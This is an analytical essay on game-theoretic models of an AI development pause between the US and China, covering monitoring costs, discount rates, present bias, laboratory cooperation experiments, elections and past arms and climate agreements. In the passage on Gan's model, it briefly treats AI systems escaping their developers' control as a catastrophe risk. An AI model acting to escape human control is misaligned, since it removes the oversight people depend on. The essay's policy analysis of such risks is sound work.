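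An agreement has to pass two tests. Monitoring must produce enough findings per month to deter cheating, and a shorter response window requires more findings. Monitoring must also cost each country no more than that country gains from the pause. With Gan's illustrative numbers, the gain is 1.5 and the cost is 27 per monthly finding, so neither country will accept more than 0.056 findings per month. That rate deters cheating only if the response window is at least 6.9 months.

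In the example, the window at the start of the pause is 12 months, the time a secret programme in the trailing country would need to catch up. It shrinks to 5.7 months by month 24 because installed computing power keeps doubling every six months, even though both countries have frozen their models. Monitoring could still deter cheating then, but each country would be left with 0.7 after paying for it, compared with 1.0 from racing, so both would refuse the agreement. Halving the cost of monitoring would keep the agreement possible until about month 32.

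Gan notes that adding discounting within the block would require more monitoring, because a late finding would hurt the cheater less. The dates in the paper are therefore the latest possible for the inputs chosen. But Gan suggests that repeated renewal, which the paper doesn't model, could make an agreement easier to sustain, since each country would also have future blocks to lose.

Under both adjustments, an impatient government would need more monitoring to be deterred within the block and would gain less from the prospect of renewal. A patient government might gain more from renewal than it loses to discounting, but nobody has calculated whether it would.

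For Fudenberg and Koh, more danger from racing makes pacing easier, but for Gan, too much danger can ruin an agreement because the victim of a breach may be too frightened to respond. In Gan's baseline, restarting recovers strategic value worth 1.2 to the victim, which outweighs the 0.8 in extra development and risk, so the threat to restart is believable. If a race carries an 80% chance of catastrophe, as in the scenario behind the paper's technical model, the leading country would rather keep waiting, and no amount of monitoring can deter its rival. The threat becomes believable after 6.1 months, once safety research has made a race more survivable, and the agreement is possible only from then until month 10.4.

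The disagreement comes from different assumptions about how a second racer affects risk. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, risk depends only on the leading firm, so the victim of a breach adds none if it races in response but stays behind. In Gan's game, two racing programmes are more dangerous than one. Gan's assumption seems more plausible for AI systems that might escape their developers' control, since this could happen in either programme. A government that relies on the threat of racing would therefore benefit from having a less dangerous response ready.

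### The case for a pause in a single round

The analysis so far assumes that states cooperate only if defection would be punished later or answered during the game. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* argues, more hopefully, that a moratorium on superintelligence can be in a state's interest even in a single round with no punishment, if losing control of AI would be bad enough.

In the model, a safe victory is worth 1, and a loss of control does harm C* to both sides, whoever causes it. (The paper calls this harm C, which here already means the payoff from mutual restraint.) A state that races gets a speed advantage over one that pauses, but if it wins, there is a 15% chance that it loses control, a risk that a pausing state does not take. The results also depend on the gap in capability, how much the winner gains over the loser, and how uncertain the route to superintelligence is.

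For two equally capable states in a winner-takes-all contest with fairly low uncertainty, the formulas in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* give two thresholds for C*, the ratio of how bad losing control would be to how good a safe victory would be. A state should pause if C* is at least about 1.6 when its rival pauses, or at least 8.9 when its rival races. Below 1.6 both states race, and above 8.9 both pause. In between, each does what it expects the other to do, so whether they pause depends on whether they trust each other to pause.

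When one state is ahead, the trailing state is harder to persuade to pause. If the leader has a 73% chance of winning when both pause, it will match a pause once C* reaches 0.4, but the trailing state will do so only once C* reaches 2.8. Lower stakes reduce the threshold. For equally capable states, it falls from 1.6 to 0.8 if the loser keeps 30% of what the winner gets.

This is a useful correction to the claim that racing is always the selfish choice, but it depends partly on how the model defines a pause. When both states pause, one of them still goes on to win, with no risk. Two equal rivals that pause each have a 50% chance of winning, so the model's "moratorium" is a slower, safe race. A treaty that permanently gave up superintelligence would offer neither state that chance, so the thresholds would not apply to it.

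Patience also matters in a single round, because it affects how a leader judges C*. Suppose the rewards of winning come at once, but a loss of control would happen ten years later and be ten times as bad as victory is good. With a discount rate of 0.2 a year, the leader would value that harm at only about 1.35 today, which is below the 1.6 needed to honour a pause. With a rate of 0.1, the figure would be about 3.7 and the leader would comply. According to the paper, the four-year presidential cycle could lead a US government to act against the country's long-term interest.

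The argument also does not show that states are currently in the cooperative range. *The Selfish Moratorium*, a companion essay from the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, says current investment and rhetoric suggest the major powers still see more benefit than cost in racing. It also accepts that trust and verification problems could block a pause both sides wanted. Its case for optimism is that concern about losing control has grown among experts, the public and governments since 2023.

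### Two players, a known risk and steady safety progress

The formal results in all four models are for two players. This limitation matters least when every player can see the others. Fudenberg and Koh show that the upper limit on a race in *Racing to Ruin* also applies to more firms, as long as each firm sees immediately when another stops. The last firm still racing prefers to stop, the second-to-last knows this, and so on back to the first. If news is slow or incomplete, each extra firm adds another way for this reasoning to fail. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* also cites earlier work on AI races as a reason to expect that more players would make a pause harder to sustain. A cap agreed between Washington and Beijing would have to control several companies on each side, so the two-player results are probably too optimistic.

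The assumption that both sides know and agree on the risk is harder to defend. Suppose two firms have α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, but one believes the hazard is 0.9 and the other believes it is 0.4. The second would rather race than pace together. Under a constant hazard, no increase in its patience would change that preference, so evidence about the danger would do more to support the cap than a stronger threat. Estimates do vary this much. The 15% risk in the single-round model is a judgement based partly on surveys in which 38% to 51% of AI researchers put the chance of a very bad outcome at 10% or more.

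The type of risk matters as well as its size. In *Racing to Ruin*, danger ends when development stops. If each new level of capability brought a permanent background risk, Fudenberg and Koh find that a firm would consider only the risk added by further development. Even a severe risk would not stop the race if it were no longer growing. Firms already facing a high risk would have little future to protect, and more impatient firms would develop further still.

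*Cooperating against Catastrophe* assumes that safety improves at a fixed speed, g, whatever the firms do. With a constant hazard of 0.9, α = 2 and β = 1, pacing is possible only if g is at least 0.1. If safety research nearly stalled, the agreed pace would be so slow that both firms would prefer the race, and greater patience would not change that. If g were above 0.55, a firm would not benefit from a breach, even one that stayed hidden forever.

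The parties can influence that speed. In Gan's model, half of ordinary safety learning requires no dedicated computing power, while the other half depends on how much computing power a country devotes to it. If the agreement also commits the trailing country to match the leader's safety research, the last date at which the pause is supportable moves from month 18.9 to month 25.5. The gain remains as long as checking the safety work raises the cost of monitoring by less than 27%.

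## Estimating how heavily a party discounts the future

To use the patience test, an analyst needs each party's effective discount rate, ρ, which nobody can observe directly. A president may care little about a cap's effects in 2036 because 2036 is far off, because someone else will be president by then, or because the cap may have collapsed for unrelated reasons. It is easier to estimate how much each cause contributes to ρ and add up the contributions.

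### The effective discount rate

A simple approximation is

ρ ≈ r + h(1 − w) + q

- r is ordinary time preference or, for a company, the cost of capital. It is the rate at which a payoff loses value just because it comes later.
- h is the yearly chance that the decision-maker leaves.
- w is the weight, from 0 to 1, that the decision-maker gives to what happens after leaving.
- q is the yearly chance that the agreement ends whatever the parties do.

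The formula comes from delaying, by a short time Δ, a benefit that a party receives only if it keeps the cap. The delay alone removes a fraction rΔ of the benefit's value. There is also a chance hΔ that the decision-maker leaves in the meantime, in which case the benefit keeps a fraction w of its value, so the expected loss is h(1 − w)Δ. There is a chance qΔ that the agreement ends and the benefit never comes, which adds an expected loss of qΔ. The decision-maker's departure and the agreement's end will almost never both fall in such a short interval, so the losses add up.

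The chance q belongs in the sum because a discount factor also includes the players' belief that they will meet again, as Dal Bó noted in *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future* (2005).

Take an illustrative leader with r = 0.05, h = 0.20, w = 0.5 and q = 0.05. The formula gives ρ = 0.05 + 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.20, a time horizon of five years. Time preference alone would have given twenty. Real values vary a lot: a politician's h and w depend on elections and successors, a company's r on what its investors demand, and q on how soon people expect AI powerful enough to make the agreement irrelevant. (For chances well above 10% a year, it is more accurate to use −ln(1 − chance), which turns a 20% yearly chance into 0.22.)

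For a leader who leaves once, the formula is exact only if w is 0 or 1. Anywhere in between, it makes the leader look too impatient, because it keeps deducting for the risk of leaving after the leader has already left. The exact weight on a payoff t years away is

e^(−(r+q)t) × [w + (1 − w)e^(−ht)]

In the example, a payoff ten years away keeps 21% of its value under the exact weights, compared with 14% under the approximation. This difference can change whether a cap passes. In the large-temptation case with a six-month response lag, the highest tolerable ρ is 0.16. The approximate rate of 0.20 is above that limit, but the exact weights are equivalent to a constant rate of about 0.15, which is below it. An analyst who gets a narrow fail from the formula should do the longer calculation.

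The formula errs in the opposite direction if a breacher's head start outlasts the agreement. It assumes that past behaviour makes no difference once a cap ends, but a party that had been secretly training better models would enter the race ahead. The prospect of collapse would then give that party an extra reason to breach as well as a weaker reason to comply, and the formula includes only the second effect. Trained models and research results remain after a treaty ends, so this is probably the more serious error for AI, especially if q is high.

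### An uncertain end and a known last date

Suppose one cap has a 10% chance of ending each year, while another expires after exactly ten years. Both last ten years on average. Under the uncertain cap, the parties can expect another ten years however long it has lasted, so the risk of its ending just adds about 0.1 to ρ. Under the fixed cap, each party has fewer remaining years of the cap to lose as time passes.

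If a response takes six months, no party can respond in time to a breach that begins in the agreement's last six months. Restraint then unravels backwards from the expiry date, as in the yearly game, and the unravelling reaches the first day in twenty steps. A faster response makes the steps shorter but does not stop the unravelling.

Dal Bó compared games of uncertain length with games of fixed length, using 390 undergraduates at the University of California, Los Angeles, who played a prisoner's dilemma in pairs for small sums of money. In half the sessions, a four-sided die rolled after each round decided whether the pair would continue, with a chance of 0, 1/2 or 3/4. In the other half, pairs played exactly one, two or four rounds, which are the average lengths those chances produce. If people cooperated more only because they expected a longer game, first-round cooperation should have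 been about the same in both kinds of session.

They did not. The table shows the share of players who cooperated, once they had played a few games and understood the rules.

| Average length | Round | Random end | Fixed end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two rounds | First | 31% | 13% |
| Two rounds | Second | 26% | 7% |
| Four rounds | First | 46% | 35% |
| Four rounds | Fourth | 35% | 11% |

In the last round of games fixed at four rounds, players cooperated about as rarely as those who met only once. When games ended at random, the cooperation rate across all rounds rose with the chance of another round, from 9% at zero to 27% at 1/2 and 37% at 3/4.

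Dal Bó also used two sets of payoffs, which allow a test of the temptation ratio. θ is 0.54 in the first set and 0.45 in the second, so when the chance of continuing is 1/2, lasting mutual cooperation is an equilibrium only with the second. Both players cooperated in 3% of rounds with the first set and 19% with the second. This difference is in the predicted direction, but even with the second set, at least one player defected in about four rounds out of five.

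Players often cooperate at first even when they know which round will be the last, although strict backward reasoning implies that they should defect from the start. Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2018) combined earlier experiments with a new one in *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, and found that players tend to cooperate until some chosen round and then defect, with that round moving earlier as they gain experience. Theorists can explain some of the delay. If there is even a small chance that the rival is committed to returning cooperation for cooperation, a player can do better by cooperating until the last few rounds. A cap with a fixed expiry date might therefore work for years, but rivals who had already watched one such cap collapse would probably abandon the next one sooner.

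### When cooperation is possible but risky

*On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette 2016, final version 2018), a survey, pooled data from 15 papers, covering 2,415 subjects and 157,170 choices. By their seventh game, 49% of players cooperated in the opening round if lasting cooperation could be an equilibrium, and 14% did if it could not. But among the conditions where it could, the rate ranged from almost nothing to 87%, so in the laboratory too, the patience test is better at ruling out cooperation than at predicting it.

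Much of that variation comes from S, the payoff from restraining alone, which the grim-trigger condition leaves out. Real players aren't sure that the rival will comply, and the more they would lose by being wrong, the less they cooperate. Dal Bó and Fréchette describe a stricter test that allows for this doubt. Suppose a party thinks it equally likely that its rival will follow grim trigger or will race from the start. Keeping the cap is then the better choice only if

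δ ≥ (T − C + R − S)/(T − S)

With the first example's payoffs of T = 10, C = 6, R = 5 and S = 0, distrust raises the δ that this cap requires from 0.8 to 0.9. In yearly terms, the highest tolerable ρ falls from 0.22 to 0.11, and the shortest time horizon more than doubles, from about four and a half years to nine and a half.

The stricter test predicts behaviour somewhat better. By the seventh game, 56% of players cooperated in the opening round where cooperation passed the stricter test, compared with 16% where it did not. Where cooperation passed only the ordinary test, players cooperated about as often as in games with a single round. For rivals that trust each other as little as Washington and Beijing do, the stricter test seems more sensible.

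The survey also suggests that people use grim trigger in practice. Researchers had estimated or asked for players' strategies under 17 sets of conditions. In 15 of them, most players used grim trigger, tit-for-tat (copying the rival's last move) or permanent defection.

### Present bias

The formula for ρ assumes that a party discounts at a steady rate. Many people instead put a special premium on whatever is available right now, which economists call present bias. The usual model multiplies every future payoff by an extra factor β, below 1, so that the weights on successive years are 1, βδ, βδ² and so on. (This β is unrelated to the one in Fudenberg and Koh's model.)

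Present bias can make a party break a cap it sincerely meant to keep. Take a government with δ = 0.85 and β = 0.6 that faces the first example's payoffs and signs a cap starting next year. On the day of signing, a breach in the cap's first year looks like a bad idea, because the gain of 4 is a year away and worth 0.6 × 0.85 × 4 = 2.04 today, while the discounted losses of 1 in every later year total 2.89. A year later, the gain of 4 is immediate and counts in full, while the later losses total only 3.4. The government breaches, even though it has learned nothing new and its rival has kept the cap.

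Without present bias, a δ of 0.85 would have passed the test, since the threshold is 0.8. This government behaves like an unbiased one with a δ of about 0.77 when deciding whether to act now. In *Repeated games with present-biased preferences*, Chade, Prokopovych and Smith (2008) prove more generally that unbiased players with a suitably lower discount factor could sustain anything that present-biased players can. Cooperation is still possible, since *Folk Theorems for Present-Biased Players* extends the classic results to such players, provided they are patient enough.

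A party like this is hard to spot in negotiations. Its diplomats can honestly say that it plans to comply, and intelligence about its intentions would confirm this. Better evidence probably comes from whether it kept earlier promises when breaking them would have brought an immediate gain.

Most laboratory games cannot reveal present bias, or even ordinary impatience, because the experimenter pays for all the rounds together at the end. Kim (2017), in *Essays on Experimental and Behavioral Economics*, points out that a player's own patience then cannot affect their choices. This could explain why Dal Bó and Fréchette found no robust link between patience and cooperation.

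Kim avoided the problem by spreading out the payments. At Brown University, 226 students played 20 games in one sitting, with a 75% chance of another round after each one. Kim then paid them for one of the games, round by round, over the following weeks or months. Students on weekly pay cooperated in 83% of opening rounds, and those on monthly pay in 71%. Across all rounds, the gap was smaller (72% against 63%) and not statistically significant.

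A third group was also paid monthly, but its first payment came a month late. The delay should make no difference to someone with a steady discount rate, because it shrinks every payoff in the same proportion. It should matter to someone with present bias, because no payoff is immediate. Cooperation in opening rounds was 83% with the delay and 71% without it. In the last game, it was 90% with the delay and 68% without it.

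In a separate online study, Kim had people play one round a week and state a plan in advance. People with stronger present bias cooperated less, but ordinary discount factors made no difference to cooperation. People whose preferences were consistent over time were less likely to depart from their plan, and those whose preferences changed during the study were more likely to break off cooperation that was already working. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to the case of a government that signs a cap in good faith and later abandons it.

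The evidence for present bias is mixed. In *Understanding Cooperation in an Intertemporal Context*, Kölle and Lauer (2020) found that people cooperate much less when the benefits are delayed, and more when the costs are. But in a 2018 version, they reported that delaying costs and benefits equally had no effect on contributions to a shared fund, whereas present bias should have caused contributions to rise. Impatience clearly reduces cooperation, but it is less certain how much of the reduction comes from people giving extra weight to the present.

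If present bias is common among governments, it strengthens the case against mild penalties. According to *Forgiveness, cooperation, and present bias in the infinitely iterated Prisoner's dilemma*, present bias undermines forgiving strategies such as tit-for-tat but makes little difference to grim trigger. In the small-temptation case, for example, the threat of permanent racing deters a party with a yearly δ of 0.9 from a breach even if β is as low as 0.05, because the losses add up over many years. If the penalty is a single year of racing, β must be at least 0.52 to deter the same party.

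### Falling behind in a simulated AI race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (July 2026), 340 people recruited online completed a race framed as AI development, each running a company against one competitor. A safe move took the company forward one step and an unsafe move one and a half. The race had a 20% chance of ending after the fifth round and after each later one, so it lasted nine rounds on average. The company that got furthest won a prize of 100 units, far more than anyone could earn from the rounds. But the more often the winner had made unsafe moves, the more likely it was to suffer a setback and lose everything. For a winner that made only unsafe moves, the risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

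Players made unsafe moves only somewhat less often when the danger was greater. They did so 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time when it was either 60% or 90%. The comparison planned in advance, between 60% and 90%, showed no effect. A player's general appetite for risk did not predict unsafe play either.

The rival's last move was the best predictor of whether a player would make an unsafe move. When the player had just been safe and the two companies were roughly level, the odds of an unsafe move were nearly twice as high after an unsafe move by the rival as after a safe one. People playing tit-for-tat behave this way, which suggests that restraint could collapse quickly after one breach.

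The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title implies. When both players had just made safe moves, the odds of an unsafe move were about a third higher for each step a player trailed by. That result was statistically significant in one of the two most complete analyses (p = 0.048) but not in the other (p = 0.113). Among players who had just made an unsafe move themselves, those further behind were slightly less likely to make another. The researchers chose these analyses after seeing their planned tests fail, and they caution against reading the results as cause and effect.

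It is still plausible that a trailing party finds restraint harder, and Gan's model reaches a similar conclusion for countries. But in the patience test, that would be a difference in temptation. Everyone in the experiment faced the same rule for when the race would end, so the results cannot show whether a longer horizon would have made people act more safely. In the experiment, an unsafe winner could also ruin only itself, whereas an AI disaster could ruin the rival that had kept the cap.

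### From students to states

The levels of patience that experimenters measure in students can't be used to estimate a government's, because no ministry plans with such steep discounting. Kim's students valued a payment a month later at 87% of its full worth on average, which compounds to about 20% over a year. They valued a payment one week later at 90%, which compounds to less than 1% over a year. But the direction of the effects might carry over. People cooperate more when the game is likely to continue and when the rewards arrive sooner.

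Even the directions need some care, because real decision-makers may react differently to a slow payoff than to an uncertain one. The formula for ρ treats the two as interchangeable, so a one-point rise in r does the same harm as a one-point rise in q. Adding r and q is correct for a party that maximises its expected payoff. But Fréchette and Yuksel (2016) compared different ways of producing the same discount rate in the laboratory, and found that players defected more, and used grim trigger less, when they expected the interaction to last longer.

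Governments and boards decide in groups, but this may not cancel out their members' impatience. In a field experiment, 425 health workers in Pakistan divided up tasks over three weeks, making some decisions individually and some collectively. IGC (2024), an economic research centre, reports that randomly formed groups showed more present bias than individuals did. This doesn't settle the matter, because a cabinet with expert staff and written procedures is very different from a random group of co-workers, but it does mean that the assumption that committees are patient needs evidence.

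Practice may be the biggest difference between experimental players and states. Dal Bó and Fréchette estimate that in people's first game, raising the chance of another round from about 10% to 90% increases first-round cooperation by only 14 percentage points. By the fifteenth game, the same change increases it by 61 points. The United States and China will not have that kind of practice with AI caps, although their advisers' understanding of the theory and their decades of experience with other treaties may partly make up for this. Still, a low ρ may do less to sustain a first cap than the results from practised players suggest.

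None of these experimenters had a player hand over to a successor during a game. Their results therefore bear on r and q but don't test h and w, which could be the largest part of ρ for political leaders.

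## Governments: elections and changes of leader

A president who signs an AI cap will eventually leave it to a successor, often on a date everyone knows in advance. A departing leader may breach the cap because the next government will face the rival's response, or a successor may abandon a cap that the departing leader kept.

In the effective discount rate, the first of these two dangers is counted in h(1 − w), where h is the yearly chance that the leader leaves office and w is the weight the leader gives to what happens afterwards. The second is counted in q, the yearly chance that the agreement ends whatever today's decision-makers do, and it makes both sides less patient because the rival also loses the cap when the agreement ends.

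### Estimating h and w

Election records give a rough value for h. Sitting US presidents ran in 12 general elections from 1948 to 2020 and won eight. A one-in-three chance of defeat every four years makes h about 0.10 a year.

The average does not show when a leader is likely to leave. A newly inaugurated US president will almost certainly still be in office a year later, while a second-term president is certain to leave on a known day. A constant h suits a prime minister whose coalition could collapse in any month, but for a US president it is better to use the dates of the term directly.

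Nobody can measure w from a record. It is higher for leaders who expect an ally to take over or who worry about their place in history. Even a leader with no interest in the next government might care whether an AI disaster kills people after the handover.

Present bias can also take a political form, in which leaders want their successors to be more far-sighted than they are themselves. In Harstad and Kessler's *Present Bias in Politics and Self-Committing Treaties*, policymakers want future environmental policy to be sustainable but are tempted to raise consumption while they are in office. More countries then sign treaties than if politicians' preferences were consistent over time, especially where politics is unstable and polarised. A president might therefore gladly sign a cap that takes effect only after the next inauguration.

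### A leader near the end of a term

Take a leader who cares only about their own term, does not discount within it, and has m years left. Keeping the cap is worth Cm. A breach brings T until the rival responds after L years, and R for the rest of the term. The leader keeps the cap if

Cm ≥ TL + R(m − L)

which rearranges to

m ≥ L × (T − R)/(C − R)

In the small-temptation case (T = 3.2, C = 2.5, R = 1.0), the multiplier is 2.2/1.5, or about 1.47, so the leader keeps the cap as long as the time left is more than about 1.47 times the response lag. In the large-temptation case (T = 20), the multiplier is about 12.7.

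The table applies this to a leader who leaves on 20 January 2029, when the current US presidential term ends.

| Response lag | Small temptation: time left when the leader would breach | Date | Large temptation: time left when the leader would breach | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 2.9 months | October 2028 | 2.1 years | December 2026 |
| 6 months | 8.8 months | April 2028 | 6.3 years | Before the term began |
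| 12 months | 17.6 months | August 2027 | 12.7 years | Before the term began |
| 24 months | 35.2 months | February 2026 | 25.3 years | Before the term began |

When the temptation is large, such a leader would breach on the first day of a four-year term if the lag were longer than about 3.8 months.

Few leaders are quite this selfish, and a little concern for what comes later can make a big difference. The most dangerous moment comes exactly one response lag before the leader leaves, because the leader can then enjoy the whole gain while the successor takes the whole response. To keep the cap at that point, the leader needs

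w ≥ (T − C)(e^((r + q)L) − 1)/(C − R)

When r and q are both 0.05 and the lag is one year, a w of 0.05 is enough to prevent a breach in the small-temptation case. In the large-temptation case, w must be at least 0.20 with a two-month lag and 0.60 with a six-month lag. With a one-year lag, even a leader who cared as much about the years after leaving office as about the years in office would breach.

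The calculation probably overstates the danger in a president's last few months, because it assumes that a breach brings benefits from its first day. Training a frontier model and putting it to use takes time, so if a president with three months left ordered a forbidden training run, most of the benefit would go to the next president.

### Why a rival might breach first

A rival that foresees a leader breaching the cap near the end of their term has less reason to keep to it until then. The rival can breach one response lag earlier, so that by the time the leader's side responds, it is about to race anyway. The rival collects the temptation payoff in the meantime and avoids being caught restraining alone. With a small temptation and a one-year lag, the rival would breach about two and a half years before the handover. A leader who expected this would want to breach even earlier, and restraint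 would unravel backwards, as it does under a cap with a fixed expiry date.

That chain depends on the rival being fairly sure of what the leader will do. Suppose the rival thinks the cap would last another five years if the leader were trustworthy. Breaching first then risks losing 1.5 a year for those five years. Gan's assumptions imply a payoff of 0.6 from restraining alone. With that payoff, the small-temptation payoffs and a one-year lag, the rival gains by breaching first only if it is at least 86% sure that the leader would breach. In the large-temptation case with a two-month lag, 61% is enough.

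So a term limit alone should not make a rival panic when the temptation is small. The danger is greater if the leader has also given the rival good reason to think w is close to zero.

### Re-election as a discipline

Elections can also make leaders more cooperative than one would expect from their remaining time in office. Conconi and Sahuguet (2009), in *Policymakers' Horizon and the Sustainability of International Cooperation*, model a prisoner's dilemma between two countries that last forever but whose leaders serve limited terms. They find that leaders who can win another term may cooperate more easily than leaders who never leave office, because voters can deny them that term.

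In an earlier version, Sahuguet and Conconi's *Re-election Incentives and the Sustainability of International Cooperation*, the two countries' leaders take office at different times, and fully efficient cooperation is possible only if they can be re-elected. But term limits can help if voters give too much weight to recent events. Leaders may then have an incentive to collude to get re-elected, and term limits remove that incentive.

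Data on military disputes support the idea that final terms matter. *Electoral Incentives, Term Limits and the Sustainability of Peace* (Conconi, Sahuguet and Zanardi, 2015) uses records from 1816 to 2001 to estimate the yearly chance of a dispute between two countries.

| Pair of countries | Yearly chance of a dispute |
|---|---|
| Two democracies without term limits | 0.16% |
| Two democracies, at least one with a leader in a first term who can run again | 0.24% |
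| Two democracies, at least one with a leader who cannot run again | 0.53% |
| Two autocracies | 0.57% |
| One democracy and one autocracy | 0.63% |

Militarised disputes were about twice as likely under a democratic leader who could not run again as under one in a first term, and two democracies with leaders who could not run again were about as likely to clash as two autocracies. These disputes include threats and shows of force as well as wars, and they differ from secretly breaking an arms agreement. The figures are better evidence that the prospect of re-election restrains leaders than of how large the effect would be for an AI cap.

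In the same results, disputes were slightly more likely between a democracy and an autocracy than between two autocracies. Elections in only one of two countries therefore seem to do little for peace between them, which is a reason for caution about the US and China.

A leader's final term could also weaken the threat that deters breaches of a cap. Haynes, cited by Conconi and colleagues, found that countries were more likely to resist threats from presidents who could not run again, apparently because they doubted the presidents' resolve. A Chinese government might similarly doubt that a departing US president would respond to a breach by restarting a costly AI race.

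### Treaties signed with an election in view

The wish to win an election can also affect which agreements a government signs. *The Political Economy of Weak Treaties* (Battaglini and Harstad, 2020) studies a government that negotiates a treaty and then faces an election. The winner decides whether to comply or accept a penalty.

Suppose, for illustration, that complying with the treaty would cost one party 2, the median voter 4 and the other party 6. If the penalty for violating it were 7, both parties would comply, so the treaty would give voters no reason to prefer either. If the penalty were 5, the median voter would want to comply but only the first party would do so, which would help that party win. If the penalty were 3, the first party would still comply but the median voter would rather accept the penalty, which would help the second party.

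So whichever party is in office can win votes by designing a treaty that the other party would handle differently. If office is valuable enough, both parties choose a weak treaty of this kind, even where a strong one would be better for the countries involved. They also promise more than they otherwise would, partly to make up for the chance that the next government will not fully comply.

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 offers some support. Battaglini and Harstad (2016), in a working-paper version, write that the US delegation had expected to promise to hold greenhouse gas emissions at their 1990 level. Vice President Al Gore, who planned to run for president in 2000, pushed the delegation to accept a 7% cut despite clear opposition in the Senate. George W. Bush won that election and dropped plans to ratify. In Canada, a Liberal government promised a 6% cut, and its Conservative successor let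 emissions rise and eventually withdrew from the protocol.

A change of government can also lead a country to ratify an agreement. Australia's conservative government signed the Kyoto Protocol in 1998 but did not ratify it, and Labor did so after taking power in 2007.

The statistical evidence is less clear. Across 151 countries and 31 environmental treaties, democracies were more likely to sign, but the results on whether they signed less effective treaties depend on the method. A simple comparison suggested that treaties cut emissions more in democracies. Battaglini and Harstad found the opposite only when they allowed for lasting differences between countries, and they call their evidence preliminary.

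An AI cap that combines ambitious limits with mild penalties shortly before an election therefore warrants suspicion. Berkowitz reports that David Sacks, a former Trump official, voiced a similar suspicion about the AI companies in September, saying that their appeals would look like "an election-season psyop" if they failed to slow down voluntarily. The White House Accord partly fits the theory, since it came five weeks before the midterms and had only moral force. But it contained no ambitious limits, and the other signatories were companies, not a foreign government.

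### Successors who do not feel bound

The chance that a successor abandons a cap depends on how often power changes hands and how often the new government rejects what the old one agreed to. From 1952 to 2024, 11 of 19 US presidential elections gave the White House to the other party. If half of these changes ended a cap, this would add about 0.09 a year to q.

The effect of American elections on ρ hardly matters in the small-temptation case, because with a one-year lag the cap can survive a total ρ of up to 1.15. In the large-temptation case with the same lag, the limit is 0.082, and American elections alone would be enough to reach it. With a six-month lag, the limit is 0.16, which leaves only about 0.07 for all other causes.

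The rival's response to a new leader also matters. McGillivray and Smith's *Trust and Cooperation Through Agent-specific Punishments* (2000) examines a version of grim trigger aimed at individual leaders. If a leader breaches, the other country refuses to cooperate until the citizens replace that leader.

Citizens will do this if the cost of replacing a leader is no more than δ(C − R)/(1 − δ), the present value of restored cooperation. A leader who knows this stands to lose both the job and whatever it is worth. If holding office is worth V a year, the leader keeps the agreement when

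δ ≥ (T − C)/(T − C + V)

Suppose a government gets a payoff of T = 4 in the period when it breaks an agreement, C = 3 in each period when both sides keep it, and R = 2 in each period after it collapses. Under ordinary grim trigger, where one violation ends cooperation permanently, the government will keep the agreement only if its discount factor δ, the weight it gives the next period's payoff relative to this one's, is at least 1/2. If the punishment is aimed at the leader instead, and the leader loses V = 10 in every later period, the minimum δ falls to 1/11.

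Voters would remove the leader even though they might well have liked the breach, because that is the quickest way to end the punishment. This gives them a reason to punish a broken promise, which many theories of democratic reliability just assume they have.

The advantage appears only if citizens can replace both leaders easily. If one leader is secure, cooperation requires as much patience as it does under an ordinary grim-trigger strategy, and once it breaks down, it may not return until that leader dies or retires. For example, Jordan's King Hussein refused to enforce sanctions on Iraq, and the Gulf states withheld economic support from Jordan for eight years after the Gulf War. The Gulf states offered help soon after he died in 1999, although his son made few changes to policy.

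The leader-specific version has two further problems as protection for an AI cap between the United States and China. It does not restrain a president who cannot run again, because that president has no future term to lose. It also assumes that a new leader can restore the old situation. If a secret breach had given one country a lasting lead, its rival would be foolish to resume restraint until it had caught up or the new leader had given up that lead.

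### What happened to military alliances

Leeds, Mattes and Vogel (2009), in *Interests, Institutions, and the Reliability of International Commitments*, examined two-country alliances between 1919 and 2001. Non-democracies were more likely to break an alliance early when a new leader drew support from different groups in society than the previous one had, but democracies were not.

Rosendorff and Smith (2015) similarly found that, in trade, a change of leader in an autocracy greatly increases the risk of a dispute at the World Trade Organization, while a change in a democracy does not and may reduce it.

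*Premature Alliance Termination* (Leeds and Savun, 2006) is the best source on the size of such effects. It covers 304 alliances formed between 1816 and 1989, of which 105 ended when a member violated the terms and another 75 ended when the members negotiated a replacement. The alliances that ended in violation had lasted 8.8 years on average. Dividing the number of violations by the total years that all 304 alliances lasted gives a rate of at most about 4% a year, which is a reasonable starting point for an analyst with no better evidence about q.

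Several changes after signing raised the rate at which alliances ended early:

- A substantial change in either member's political institutions raised it by 53%.
- A fall in the outside threat to either member raised it by 62%, although this result depended on how Leeds and Savun defined a fall.
- A change of more than 10% in either member's share of world power raised it by 88%.

The 53% figure is for a move towards or away from democracy, so it should not be applied to an ordinary election. The figure for changes in power may be more worrying for an AI cap, because AI itself could shift power between the members. In *Alliance Reliability in Times of War*, Leeds (2003) similarly found that, between 1816 and 1944, changes in power or in how a state makes policy strongly predicted broken promises to fight alongside an ally. Major powers were more likely than other states to break these promises.

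Across 304 alliances, democratic members had a 55% lower risk of violation. Links to cooperation outside military affairs lowered the risk by 62%. Formal ratification made no significant difference to violations, though it made renegotiation less likely.

An alliance is an imperfect comparison for a cap between rivals, because allies usually share an enemy and want each other to become stronger, whereas parties to a cap fear each other's strength. The findings are better evidence of how faithfully countries keep their word after a change of leader than of how tempting a breach would be.

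### American agreements that failed and survived

Recent American history looks less reassuring than the alliance data. The table compares three arms treaties that the Senate approved with two agreements that presidents made without its approval.

| Agreement | How the United States joined | What later presidents did |
|---|---|---|
| Iran nuclear deal, 2015 | Obama's decision, without a Senate vote | Trump left in 2018 |
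| Paris Agreement on climate, 2015 | Obama's decision, without a Senate vote | Trump left in 2020, Biden rejoined in 2021 and Trump left again in 2026 |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972 | Nixon, with Senate approval | Five presidents kept it before George W. Bush left in 2002 |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, 1987 | Reagan, with Senate approval | Four presidents kept it before Trump left in 2019 |
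| New START, 2010 | Obama, with Senate approval | Trump kept it, Biden extended it and it expired in February 2026 |

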